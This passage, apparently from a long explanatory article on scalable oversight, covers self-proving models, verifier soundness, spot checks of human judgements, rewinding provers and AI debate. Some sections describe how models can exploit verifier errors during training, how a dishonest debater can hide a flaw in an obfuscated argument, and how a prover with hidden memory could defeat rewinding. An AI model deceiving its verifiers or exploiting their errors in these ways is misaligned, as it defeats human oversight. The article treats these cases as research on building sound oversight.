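The same program queries the model in training and in use, on inputs from the same μ, so the factor C from the first section is 1. Even the unusual queries that a protocol generates from ordinary inputs, such as the half-mixed matrices in the proof for the permanent, appear as often in training as in use. In Transcript Learning, by contrast, the recorded queries depend on the honest prover's replies, so a model that replies differently may then receive a query that no transcript contains.

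A model trained with RLVF learns nothing from rejected conversations, so RLVF can't start with a model that never proves anything. Amit and colleagues therefore use Transcript Learning to train a model that sometimes succeeds, then improve it with RLVF.

### Writing out the steps

An honest prover usually sends the shortest possible proof, but a model may find it easier to produce the proof after writing out some working. The third method, Annotated Transcript Learning, adds this working to the recorded transcripts. For the GCD, it consists of the first T steps of the extended Euclidean algorithm. For 84 and 30, the steps are:

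| Step | Current number | How many 84s it uses | Times the next number fits into it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 84 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 1 | 4 |

The algorithm first computes 84 − 2·30 = 24, then 30 − 24 = 6. It stops there because 6 divides 24, so 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. Substituting for 24 gives 6 = 30 − (84 − 2·30) = −1·84 + 3·30, so the coefficients are −1 and 3.

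The model learns to write the answer 6, then the steps, then the coefficients. A simple program removes the steps before the verifier checks the proof, so they can't affect soundness. Because the answer comes first, the steps can help the model only with the proof.

### Results

Amit and colleagues trained small language models with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on only GCD problems. They drew the numbers log-uniformly between 1 and 10,000, so numbers with one, two, three and four digits were about equally common. They tested each model on 1,000 pairs that were not in its training data.

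| Training method | Right answers | Answers proved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers only | 99.8% | no proofs attempted |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then RLVF | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The accuracies of the three self-proving models are too close to separate with 1,000 test pairs, but the differences in proofs are far larger than chance would produce. Annotation was also much cheaper. Those runs took about 75 minutes each, while the single RLVF run took over a month on one graphics processor. (The paper's figures for the RLVF run vary a little: it starts at 40% or 48% verifiability and ends at 78.3% or 79.3%.)

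At every T tested, annotated models trained on T steps of Euclid's algorithm proved their answers for more pairs than the algorithm can finish within T steps. This suggests that the models do more than carry out the algorithm on the page.

The table also shows how often the verifier rejects correct answers. It rejects every wrong answer from both models. With Transcript Learning alone, it rejects 39.7% of all answers, although only 1.2% are wrong. About 97% of the rejected answers are therefore correct, so a rejection is weak evidence of a mistake. With the annotated model, it rejects 4.0% of answers and 1.4% are wrong, so about a third of the rejected answers are wrong. A user who skipped the verifier would receive an answer every time, and about one in 80 would be wrong.

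### Being right without a proof

A model can find GCDs by a method that produces no coefficients. Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained similar models on numbers up to a million and worked out their method from their answers. The models had learned to test for certain divisors and gave the largest one that divided both numbers. For numbers written in base 10, the first divisors they learned were products of 2s and 5s, which can be detected from the last digits. Such a model answers 2 instead of 6 for 84 and 30, because it can't test for 3.

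Charton notes that this method is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. It treats all pairs with the same GCD alike, but such pairs can have quite different coefficients. The pair 84 and 66 also has GCD 6, and its Euclidean coefficients are 4 and −5. Finding the coefficients requires the numbers' relative size as well as their shared divisors. Amit and colleagues largely followed Charton's setup and used base 210 because it has four different prime factors, so their models may have found GCDs in much the same way.

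The method scores well because small GCDs are common. About 61% of random pairs have GCD 1, so a model that always answers 1 is right that often. Charton's base-10 model was 84.7% accurate, yet it could recognise only 13 of the GCDs from 1 to 100. It answered 1 for essentially every pair with GCD 7. A Bézout verifier would reject all those answers, however often the user asked again, but the user can't tell from the accuracy figure which pairs are affected.

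There is a similar gap between writing computer programs and proving them correct. On VeriContest, a set of competitive-programming problems, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 92.18% of problems on the first attempt. Given correct code and a formal specification, it proved that the code met the specification for only 13.95%. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translated the 1,007 problems into 1,325 theorems in the proof language Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

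The two results come from different proof systems. GPT-5.5 had one attempt, while Opus could revise its proof after each of up to 40 checks. Opus needed more than one check for 29% of the theorems. Some of the gap evidently came from the tools and the number of attempts. Retrying is safe when the verifier accepts no false proofs.

Training one model both to answer and to prove may also slightly reduce accuracy, as the fall from 99.8% to about 99% suggests. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes keeping a fixed solver and training a separate prover to justify the solver's answer. For the GCD, this would preserve the first model's 99.8% accuracy, but the share of answers proved would still depend on the prover.

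### Questions and inputs outside the training data

In this protocol, the prover sends one message and the verifier checks it without sending any queries, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can handle unfamiliar ones. RLVF would include a verifier's queries in training, but these results give no evidence of how well a model would learn to answer them.

Proofs with several rounds seem to be harder for current models. On Shu and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol proved 69% of the 36 mathematical cases that need only one message and just over half of those that need several rounds. GPT-5.6 Terra proved about 55% of the one-message cases, more than twice its rate on those with several rounds. The two groups contain different problems, so the number of rounds may not be the only reason for the gap. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that each additional check is another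 chance for a true claim to fail.

Even in the GCD experiment, the annotated model's 96% acceptance rate applies only to log-uniform pairs. If a user picks both numbers uniformly between 1 and 10,000, the largest pairs are about 85 times as likely as in training, so C is about 85. The bound on the rejection rate is then 85 × 4% = 340%, which is useless because it exceeds 100%. If the user asks about ten-digit numbers, no finite C exists, and the verifier may reject every answer, though it still won't accept a wrong one.

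### Problems built backwards from their answers

For many problems, nobody has an efficient program that can play the honest prover, so Transcript Learning has no proofs to record. Amit and colleagues suggest starting from a proof and constructing a problem that it solves. In cryptography, for instance, one may need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring a large number is hard, but one can choose some primes, multiply them together, add 1 and test whether the result is prime, and a few attempts will probably produce a prime. The resulting problems should have the same distribution as the ones users will bring, but Amit and colleagues warn that the method of construction can bias them.

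Charton made one set of GCD training pairs by choosing the GCD first, uniformly from 1 to 100, and then multiplying two numbers with no common factor by it. Only 1% of these pairs have GCD 1. In one run, a model trained on them was right on 81% of ordinary random pairs at one point, 6% after 300,000 more examples, and 4% after another 300,000. The model could not distinguish pairs with GCD 1 from pairs with GCD 3, 7 or 19. Because these GCDs were equally common in training, its answer for the whole group kept changing.

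A larger example comes from integration, where one can check an answer by differentiating it. In *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (2019), Guillaume Lample and François Charton generated some training problems backwards, by differentiating random functions, and others forwards, by integrating random functions with a computer algebra system. With 50 guesses per problem, a model trained only on backward problems solved 99.7% of new backward problems but only 27.5% of forward ones. It had learned that an integral is usually shorter than the original expression, and it failed on simple functions such as x⁵ sin(x). A model trained on backward problems, forward problems and a third kind solved 94.3% of the forward ones.

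Adding a few ordinary problems to the training data can sometimes greatly improve a model's results on such problems. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) trained models to find functions that prove a physical system will settle to rest. A model trained on a million backward examples solved nearly all new backward problems but only 35% of one set of forward problems, which required a slightly different kind of function. Adding 300 forward examples raised this to 89%. But the forward examples came from an existing solver that works only on small systems, and a developer without such a solver would have no source for them.

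### Each task needs its own sound verifier

Bézout's identity gives an exact test only for the GCD. Each new task needs its own verifier and a proof that the verifier is sound. Amit and colleagues also train a separate model for each task, and they mention a single model that can satisfy many verifiers as a natural next step.

A sound verifier may also check a different statement from the one the user has in mind. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) reproduced a system that writes programs with proofs in the language Dafny. The Dafny checker accepted 99.1% of the system's output on a standard set of problems. But only 1.9% of the output was tied to the external specification of what the program should do, so the rest could have passed without proving anything of interest.

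Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a close relative of RLVF, is now a common way to train language models. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced RLVR, in which a program rewards the model if its answer matches a known one or satisfies some constraint. Amit and colleagues regard RLVR as an implementation of RLVF. However, the program can match answers only when the trainer already has them, so matching can't protect a user who asks a new question.

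If the verifier can make mistakes, training may also teach the model to exploit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that the feedback available during training is generally not enough to detect this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews one experiment in which training against a yes-or-no judge collapsed in five of ten runs. The judge accepted some wrong answers, 88% of which were empty.

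If some wrong answer to some question always passes the verifier, then s = 1, and the bound β − s guarantees nothing about accuracy even when the acceptance rate β is perfect. With the Bézout verifier, s = 0, so the model can raise its acceptance rate only by proving more right answers. Few everyday tasks have such a verifier, and for many the only standard of correctness is human judgment.

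## Computations that rely on human judgement: one prover and spot checks

Complexity theorists model a human judge as an oracle, a function that anyone can query but nobody can inspect. A database such as the web can also be an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* gives the example of a language model that writes long legal contracts. Only an expert can judge whether each passage is right, and having the expert read a whole contract to produce a single training label would cost far too much. The developer wants the model to prove what the expert would conclude, with the expert answering only a few questions.

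### Questions that no judge can answer

In the proof for the permanent, the verifier can ask about matrices with seven-digit entries because the permanent has a formula that works for any numbers. Logical operations have formulas too. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then xy is 1 exactly when both are 1, and 1 − x swaps 0 and 1. Shamir's theorem about polynomial memory depends on rewriting a computation as formulas like these and evaluating them at numbers other than 0 and 1.

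There is no formula for a human judge's answers. Suppose each question to the judge is a string of two bits, and the judge answers yes to 01 and 10 and no to 00 and 11. The simplest polynomial with these values is x + y − 2xy, which equals −22 at x = 3 and y = 5. The verifier can't get this number by asking the judge for it, because each bit of a question must be 0 or 1. It would have to ask all four possible questions and combine the answers. For 40-bit questions, it would need about a trillion answers.

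The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team therefore uses the rule of thumb that an interactive proof matters for AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that its guarantees hold for any oracle that the prover and the verifier can both query. *How to Avoid Debate* starts from this rule. The algebraic proofs do not relativise. The rule applies only to tasks that only something like a human judge can settle, so it does not rule out an exact verifier like the one for the GCD.

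A proof system with one prover can't relativise for every computation and still be efficient. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved this for computations that query a random oracle, whose answers are independent coin tosses. For example, a computation might make a million yes-or-no queries and output whether the number of yes answers is odd. A dishonest prover can reverse the output by changing one answer. A verifier that checks a thousand answers at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the change, and because the answers are independent, it can't infer the rest from the ones it checks.

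Debate avoids this problem because the opponent can point to the false answer, but its guarantee depends on that opponent. The alternative is to keep one prover and allow only computations whose output stays the same if a small number of answers are wrong.

### Proofs that survive a few wrong entries

Complexity theorists have studied a similar kind of tolerance in written proofs. A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a string written so that a verifier can check a claim by reading a few randomly chosen positions. Every true claim in NP has such a proof of polynomial length, and the number of positions the verifier reads doesn't grow with the claim's length. Paradise (2020), in *Smooth and Strong PCPs*, calls a PCP smooth if the verifier is equally likely to read each position.

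Graph colouring is a simple example. The prover claims that the points can be coloured with two colours so that the ends of every line differ, and the proof lists the colour of each point. The verifier picks a random line and compares its two ends. If every point has the same number of lines, the proof is smooth, and changing the colours of a fraction δ of the points spoils at most a fraction 2δ of the lines. *Rigid Matrices From Rectangular PCPs* (Bhangale, Harsha and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact about such graphs in its sketch of a proof about matrices. In a star-shaped graph, where all the lines meet at one central point, every check reads the centre, so a single wrong colour there makes the verifier reject every time.

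To derive the general bound, suppose a correct proof has n positions and the verifier reads at most q of them. The probabilities of reading each position add up to the expected number of positions read, which is at most q. In a smooth proof these n probabilities are equal, so each is at most q/n. Now suppose δn of the positions are corrupted. By the union bound, the verifier reads a corrupted position with probability at most δn × q/n = qδ. Otherwise, it reads the same values as in the correct proof and accepts. So it accepts with probability at least 1 − qδ.

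If the verifier makes q = 3 queries and δ = 1% of the entries are wrong, it accepts at least 97% of the time, wherever the errors are. A model that supplied the entries would therefore not need to get every one right. Its developer could measure δ by grading entries at uniformly random positions in the proofs of typical claims. The verifier's queries would follow the same distribution, so C would be 1.

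Paradise also considers strong PCPs, in which the verifier rejects a flawed proof with probability at least αδ, where α is a constant and δ is the fraction of positions where the proof differs from the nearest correct one. Paradise proves that every problem in NP has PCPs that are both smooth and strong. For these, the probability of rejection is between αδ and qδ. A developer could therefore estimate the model's error rate, up to a constant factor, from how often the verifier rejects true claims. But a strong verifier must also sometimes reject proofs whose errors are harmless to the claim.

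Bhangale and colleagues describe a long series of papers showing that smooth proofs can be only slightly longer than the original proof, with a verifier that runs in much less time than it would need to read that proof. These results don't solve the problem of the judge, because the standard constructions are algebraic and apply to computations that somebody can write down in full. Smoothness also helps only with completeness, by letting an honest prover make a few mistakes. A verifier that consults a judge needs soundness as well, which requires a different kind of tolerance.

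### Robust computations

*How to Avoid Debate* calls a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of its oracle answers change. The paper argues that this is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being correct is unreliable.

Suppose the prover claims a false output. It writes down an answer for every question in the computation and proves that these answers lead to the claimed output. This proof can be algebraic and doesn't involve the judge, because the recorded answers are data. If the recorded answers lead to a false output, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of them are wrong. The verifier picks t questions at random and asks the judge to answer them. All t recorded answers are right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ, which is less than e^(−εt).

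With t = 2/ε, the verifier accepts a false output at most 13.5% of the time, and with t = 4/ε at most 1.8%. For ε = 10%, the verifier asks the judge 20 or 40 questions, whether the computation contains a thousand or a billion. The verifier asks the judge only ordinary questions from the computation.

Whether this helps with the contract depends on how the expert's answers combine into a verdict. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and passes if at least 80% of them are sound. If 950 are sound, 151 answers would have to change for the contract to fail, so ε is 15% and 2/ε is about 14. If instead every passage must be sound, one changed answer reverses the verdict on a perfect contract, so the computation isn't robust.

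*How to Avoid Debate* suggests adding redundancy by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority. This makes the strict rule only slightly robust. With nine experts per passage there are 9,000 answers, and changing five answers about one passage is still enough to reverse the verdict on that passage and on the contract. So ε is just under 1/1,800, and 2/ε is about 3,600 questions, which is fewer than 9,000 but more than the 1,000 needed to ask one expert about each passage. Spot checks work well for conclusions that rest on many small pieces of evidence, but poorly for finding a single fatal flaw.

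### Questions that depend on earlier answers

The prover has to fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise it could answer those correctly and lie about the rest. The verifier also has to know that the recorded questions are the ones that actually arise in the computation.

If all the questions depend only on the input, a separate interactive proof can confirm that the sampled questions are the right ones. The case where later questions depend on earlier answers is harder. For example, the judge might first decide which country's law applies to a contract, with the next 999 questions following from that decision. A prover that lies about the first answer can then truthfully answer 999 questions about the wrong country's law. Under the definition in *How to Avoid Debate*, an answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question actually asked in that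 run. Only 0.1% of the answers are wrong here, so the computation is not even 0.1%-robust unless both choices of law lead to the same output.

Even for a robust computation, the verifier needs a way to hold the prover to one set of answers. Suppose the questions come in two levels, with the second depending on the first. The verifier reads only a few of the first-level answers, so its checks show only that the second-level questions follow from some list of answers close to the true one. There may be many such lists, and a dishonest prover could choose among them after seeing which answers the verifier will read.

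*How to Avoid Debate* solves this by having the prover send a checksum of each level at the start. The checksums come from error-correcting codes, and any two different lists that are both close to the true one have different checksums. At most one nearby list therefore matches each checksum, so the prover can't switch to another. The judge has to answer roughly d/ε questions, where d is the number of levels. However, the checksums are long, growing with ε times the total number of questions, so the verifier saves more on judgements than on computing time.

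A cryptographic version takes less work. The prover arranges the questions and answers in a hash tree. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each entry, then of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash is left, which it sends to the verifier. To reveal one entry out of a million, it sends that entry and about 20 hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path to the top. Changing an entry afterwards would require two different inputs with the same hash, which should be infeasible to find. The verifier then opens 2/ε random entries, no matter how many levels there are. But soundness now holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, and it relies on an unproven assumption about the hash function.

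### Oracles that are polynomials

*How to Avoid Debate* also considers oracles with an algebraic structure, for which the computation doesn't have to be robust. Here the oracle O is a low-degree polynomial, and the verifier may query it at any number in a finite field.

The prover finds a polynomial G whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the questions in the computation. It then computes F(z) = O(G(z)), whose values at the same points are the answers. It commits to both polynomials and proves that these questions and answers lead to the claimed output. The verifier picks a random field element u, obtains G(u) and F(u), and uses one oracle query to check that F(u) = O(G(u)). If the prover used a different F, the two sides of this equation are equal for only a tiny fraction of field elements, so the check will almost certainly fail.

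Human judgement is not a polynomial, but a database stored as a table of N bits can be extended to one, like x + y − 2xy in the two-bit example. Someone the verifier trusts must be able to evaluate this extension at u, which in general involves all N entries.

In this variant, if a learned prover gets even one of the values it uses to build F wrong, it ends up with a different polynomial and will almost certainly fail the random check. A prover for the permanent could use self-correction first, because the permanent is a polynomial, but that remedy isn't available when the computation relies on a human judge.

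### Rewinding the prover

Unlike a classical verifier, a verifier that runs the prover on its own computer can save the prover's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask a different question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace both the long checksums and the cryptography.

The benefit comes from the prover forgetting earlier questions. Suppose a prover falsely claims that the corners of a triangle can be coloured with two colours so that every pair differs. The verifier picks two corners at random and asks for their colours. A prover that remembers the first question can answer "red" and then "blue", and pass every time. If the verifier restores the saved state between the two questions, the prover's answer about each corner can't depend on the other question. Its answers then amount to a fixed colouring,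 in which at least one of the three pairs must match. The verifier catches the false claim with probability at least 1/3 per round, so the prover's chance of surviving 20 rounds is at most about one in 3,300.

The general argument is the same. Let s(q) be the prover's answer to question q from the saved state. These answers form a complete string, even though nobody has written it down, and every answer the verifier receives is an entry in that string. The prover therefore does no better than one that sends the whole string in advance, so the soundness error does not increase. A second prover in a separate room can serve the same purpose, but the standard construction divides the chance of catching a false claim by the number of questions.

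In the protocol of Guan and colleagues, the prover runs the computation and records every oracle answer and the result of every logical step. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code and proves that the record follows the circuit and ends in the claimed output. The verifier then picks about 1.8/ε oracle questions at random. For each one, the prover helps the verifier decode the question and the recorded answer, and the verifier puts the question to the oracle and compares the two answers. The verifier accepts a false output in one run with probability at most 1/3. It can repeat the run from the initial state, and the repetitions are independent because the prover keeps no memory between runs.

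The prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. After the verifier reads the circuit once, its remaining work depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The number of levels no longer affects how many questions the judge must answer. Soundness holds even against provers with unlimited computing power.

Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind. A plain language model's state is essentially the text so far, which is easy to restore. An agent that can write to a file, leave a note on a website or message another copy of itself could carry information across a rewind. The snapshot must also include the prover's source of randomness. A customer who reaches a model through a company's servers has to trust the company to rewind all of this. The corrector for the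 permanent also needed separate conversations, but only to get the right answer, whereas here a prover with hidden memory can get a false claim accepted.

Rewinding also saves computation. Guan and colleagues replaced the cryptographic commitments in an existing proof system for a standard hash function with rewinding, which made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast. Part of the speedup comes from a lower security requirement, because a rewound prover gets only one attempt per run, in front of the verifier, while a cheating prover in the cryptographic system can retry in private any number of times.

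### The experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They took the idea from the first debate experiment, in which a weak judge is given only a few pixels of an image. Their oracle is a classifier that guesses the digit from six non-zero pixels and is right for 59.4% of random six-pixel views. The computation takes a candidate digit, runs the oracle on many random views of one image, and outputs whether the oracle guesses that digit for more than half of them.

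The number of oracle questions (oracle gates in the circuit) ranged from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million). The soundness error was 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The results are medians over up to 50 images.

| Oracle gates | Queries by the verifier | Verifier's time, relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time, relative to direct evaluation |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2⁸ | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
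| 2¹⁶ | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 2²² | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 2²⁶ | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of queries hardly changes because the median robustness stays between 0.30 and 0.32. At ε = 0.31, the probability that about 76 samples miss all the wrong answers is near 2⁻⁴¹. The time comparison puts the protocol at a disadvantage because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers beforehand, so direct evaluation only had to look them up. If a person had to give each answer, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than the time spent on arithmetic.

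The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, and it leaves the main assumption untested. They chose the first 50 images with a robustness of at least 1/8 in the smallest circuit. For these majority votes, ε = 0.31 means that 81% of the views vote for the right digit, well above the classifier's 59.4% average, so the images are easier than most. The experiment used random views, but debaters would choose which pixels to reveal. The efficiency figures come from honest provers. The experiment did not test provers that try to cheat, so soundness rests on the proof.

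A majority vote doesn't need a prover. Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could estimate the result by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The protocol is needed when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the experiment includes no such case. Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring the prover's state uses no resources, which would not be true for a large model.

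### What a learned prover would face

Both papers assume an honest prover that knows the oracle's answer to every question. For the largest digit circuit, that means 67 million answers. Collecting that many human judgements for one proof is impractical, so a model would have to predict them, and some of its predictions would be wrong.

Suppose a fraction δ of the predictions in a run are wrong. If δ is at most ε, robustness ensures that the output is still right, so the model's claim is true. But a verifier that checks 76 answers and requires all of them to be correct will accept with probability only about (1 − δ)⁷⁶. This is 93% when δ is 0.1%, 47% when δ is 1%, and 2% when δ is 5%.

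The verifier picks its sample at random from the questions that arise in the computation, so it doesn't matter which ones the model gets wrong. If the developer measures δ by running the computation on typical inputs and having the judge grade a random selection of the answers, C is 1. If the errors cluster on particular inputs, the verifier accepts more runs on average than the formula gives, and the runs it rejects are mostly those with many errors.

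The remedy is to allow a few mismatches, as in the graph game. A moderate sample is enough when δ is well below ε, the mismatch rate that a false claim must exceed. The table gives the chance that an honest but imperfect model passes three such tests. At ε = 0.31, each test accepts a false output less than once in a trillion runs, counting only the risk from sampling.

| Model's error rate | 76 samples, no errors allowed | 120 samples, up to 5 errors | 210 samples, up to 20 errors |
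|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 93% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 2% | 44% | 99.8% |

For a model with a 1% error rate, asking the judge 44 extra questions raises the acceptance rate from 47% to 99.9%. The number of samples needed increases sharply as the model's error rate δ approaches ε. If ε is 1% and the model is perfect, about 460 samples are enough to catch a false output 99% of the time. If the model's error rate is 0.5%, it takes about 6,000 samples to reduce the chances of accepting a false output and of rejecting a correct one to 1% each.

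The same allowance can cover an inconsistent judge. The theory treats the oracle as a fixed function, but a person may answer the same question differently on different days. If the judge's answers vary at random in 2% of cases, an honest prover's mismatch rate rises by up to two percentage points. But errors that the judge makes every time are part of the oracle, so the proof establishes what follows from the judge's answers, including the mistaken ones.

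### What must still be exact

The allowance applies only to the recorded oracle answers. The prover must still carry out every logical step correctly given those answers, encode the record without error and send exactly the right polynomials. The verifier checks these parts with equations, and a wrong value in the equations will usually make at least one fail. If a neural network had to produce 10,000 such values, each with an independent 0.1% chance of error, it would get them all right about once in 22,000 runs.

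The model only has to supply the predictions. An ordinary program can do the rest, since the honest prover's algorithm is explicit and takes time proportional to the size of the circuit. All the learned errors are then in the predictions, where the verifier can tolerate them.

A user who can run that program can probably use a simpler method. The user runs the computation on a trusted computer, lets the model answer each question meant for the judge as it comes up, and saves the answers to a file. The judge then grades a random sample of them. If few enough are wrong, robustness guarantees the output, with no encoding, polynomials or rewinding. This saves as many human judgements as the full protocols do. The full protocols are worth using when the verifier can't run the computation even once, or has no trusted computer big enough for it.

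In every version the user also needs to know ε, which the protocol does not provide. Guan and colleagues could calculate it exactly because they had the oracle's answer for every view of every image. A user with a human judge does not have those answers. The robustness of a vote also depends on how close the vote is. Suppose the user assumes ε = 0.31 when a false output actually requires only 2% of the answers to be wrong. A prover that falsifies 2% of them passes the strict test with 76 samples about 22% of the time. It passes the test that allows five errors in 120 about 97% of the time, so a verifier that tolerates some errors from an imperfect model depends even more on an accurate estimate of ε.

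## Debate: when a debater picks the next question

Spot checks will probably miss a single fatal mistake, but in a debate a second model can point directly to it. Debate also lets one of the players influence which questions come up, and the player arguing for the truth has to handle all of them.

### Recursive debate

The prime-counting game is an example of recursive debate. Alice supports her answer with answers to easier sub-questions, and Bob chooses one of these to dispute. They repeat this until they reach a sub-question the judge can settle.

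*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains how much writing the recursion should save. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can follow, and explaining each one to a person takes another 1,000 steps. The full explanation has a million steps, but Alice writes only 2,000 if she explains just the step that Bob disputes.

Suppose that every answer rests on seven sub-questions, three levels deep. The tree then has 7 + 49 + 343 = 399 sub-questions. If Alice is right about the main question, a dishonest Bob wins by leading her to any sub-question she gets wrong. If she has an independent 1% chance of error on each, she gets about four wrong on average and has a 1.8% chance of getting them all right. Random choices would reach a particular bottom-level question in one of every 343 debates on average. If Bob knows that Alice gets that question wrong, he can reach it every time,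 so C can be as high as 343.

If Alice is wrong about the main question, an honest Bob has to pick a false answer at every level. Sometimes he knows that one of the answers is false but cannot tell which.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. Bob can refute this without finding a divisor. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For 8,051 the remainder is 2,274, so the number is not prime. The calculation takes about a dozen squarings. (Some composite numbers pass this simple test, but the Miller–Rabin test, a refinement of it, catches them.)

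Alice argues that 8,051 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a divisor between 2 and 89. She splits these numbers into four ranges, 2–23, 24–45, 46–67 and 68–89, and claims that none of them contains a divisor. Bob has to pick the range where she is wrong. Here he can try the divisions and find 83 in the last range.

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly show that it is composite, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. He knows that one of Alice's four ranges contains a factor, but neither of them knows which. If he guesses, he has a one in four chance of being right, and Alice then splits the range he picked into four. Reaching a single candidate takes about 512 splits, so he would almost never guess right every time.

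*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, introduced this example to illustrate obfuscated arguments, a problem they had seen in debates between people about physics. A dishonest debater can pick a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, assume it, and repeat. The debater soon has either a true claim to defend or several useful falsehoods to build on, without knowing which subclaims are false. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

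The judge cannot just reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because honest arguments can be long too. Two honest physics arguments, drawn as trees, each had around 30 nodes with less than half of the tree expanded. A dishonest opponent can claim that one of the steps in an honest argument must be wrong without saying which. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be right in the honest argument and almost certainly all right in a dishonest one.

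Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example itself to make debate fail, because an honest debater could argue that a mistake in the theorem behind the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. They saw no comparable way to tell the physics arguments apart.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob test Alice with a puzzle whose answer he already knows. He multiplies two primes of his choice and asks a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the product. If the copy claims to know but answers wrongly, Bob can prove the error. However, the test only works if the copy can't distinguish his puzzle from a real one, and for some problems Bob has no efficient way to produce such puzzles together with their solutions.

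### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice writes out the entire argument in steps a person could check, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks it. Each step is either a mechanical operation or a single human judgement, which the theory assumes both models can predict. There is no recursion to exploit, so Alice can no longer claim that RSA-2048 is prime by dividing up the possible factors. She would have to write out about 2¹⁰²⁴ divisions.

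Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work is roughly proportional to T, while the number of human judgements doesn't grow with T. But T can be very large, because a model may answer quickly using patterns it learned from a vast amount of text, and a justification that a person could follow might have to go through much of that text again.

An honest Alice also has to get every step of this long argument right, because a good Bob will point to any mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether provers that predict human judgements only approximately would be good enough.

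The debate protocol for human judgements that vary at random tolerates small errors in the probabilities Alice states. At each step, she gives the probability that a person would answer yes, and the judge estimates the disputed probability by asking repeatedly. If changing all of these probabilities by up to some amount changes the final probability by less than that amount, the judge accepts Alice's figure when it is within 1/600 of the estimate. With the paper's constants, this check takes about 20 million human judgements, however long the argument is.

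### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras bring back the recursion but have Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice decides which estimate to challenge.

Suppose the debate has three rounds of splitting, with seven subclaims in each (d = 3 and q = 7). It goes like this:

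1. Alice states whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is. A trusted random draw turns his probability into a yes or no, and Alice gains a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into seven subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines how the answers to the subclaims settle the claim.
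3. Bob gives a probability for each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations of answers. A random draw from this distribution picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
4. Alice receives a weight times (verdict − Bob's earlier estimate) if she said "too low", and minus that amount if she said "too high". Whatever she gains, Bob loses.
5. Alice picks one of the subclaims, and the next round starts from Bob's probability for it.

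After the third split, human judgement replaces the random verdict. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she cannot tailor it to how the debate went.

The weights grow by a factor of ρ each round, where ρ measures how sensitive an argument may be to small errors. The table uses ρ = 4. Its last column matters when Bob lies.

| Stage | Bob's estimate being tested | What Alice compares it with | Weight | Smallest error if Bob has kept up a complete lie |
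|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Start | main claim | Alice's own answer | 1/256 | 1 |
| Round 3 | main claim | his estimates for its subclaims | 1/64 | 1 |
| Round 2 | subclaim chosen in round 3 | his estimates for its subclaims | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Round 1 | subclaim chosen in round 2 | his estimates for its subclaims | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Round 0 | subclaim chosen in round 1 | human judgement | 1 | 1/64 |

This protocol is from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. The 2025 version used a stability condition with two parameters, ε and ρ. UK AISI describes that condition as autoregressive, meaning it took the subclaims in order, with each estimate depending on the answers to earlier ones. In the corrected version, Bob gives one joint distribution for all the subclaims, and a single parameter, ρ, limits the effect of errors of every size and also sets the weights.

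### Stability

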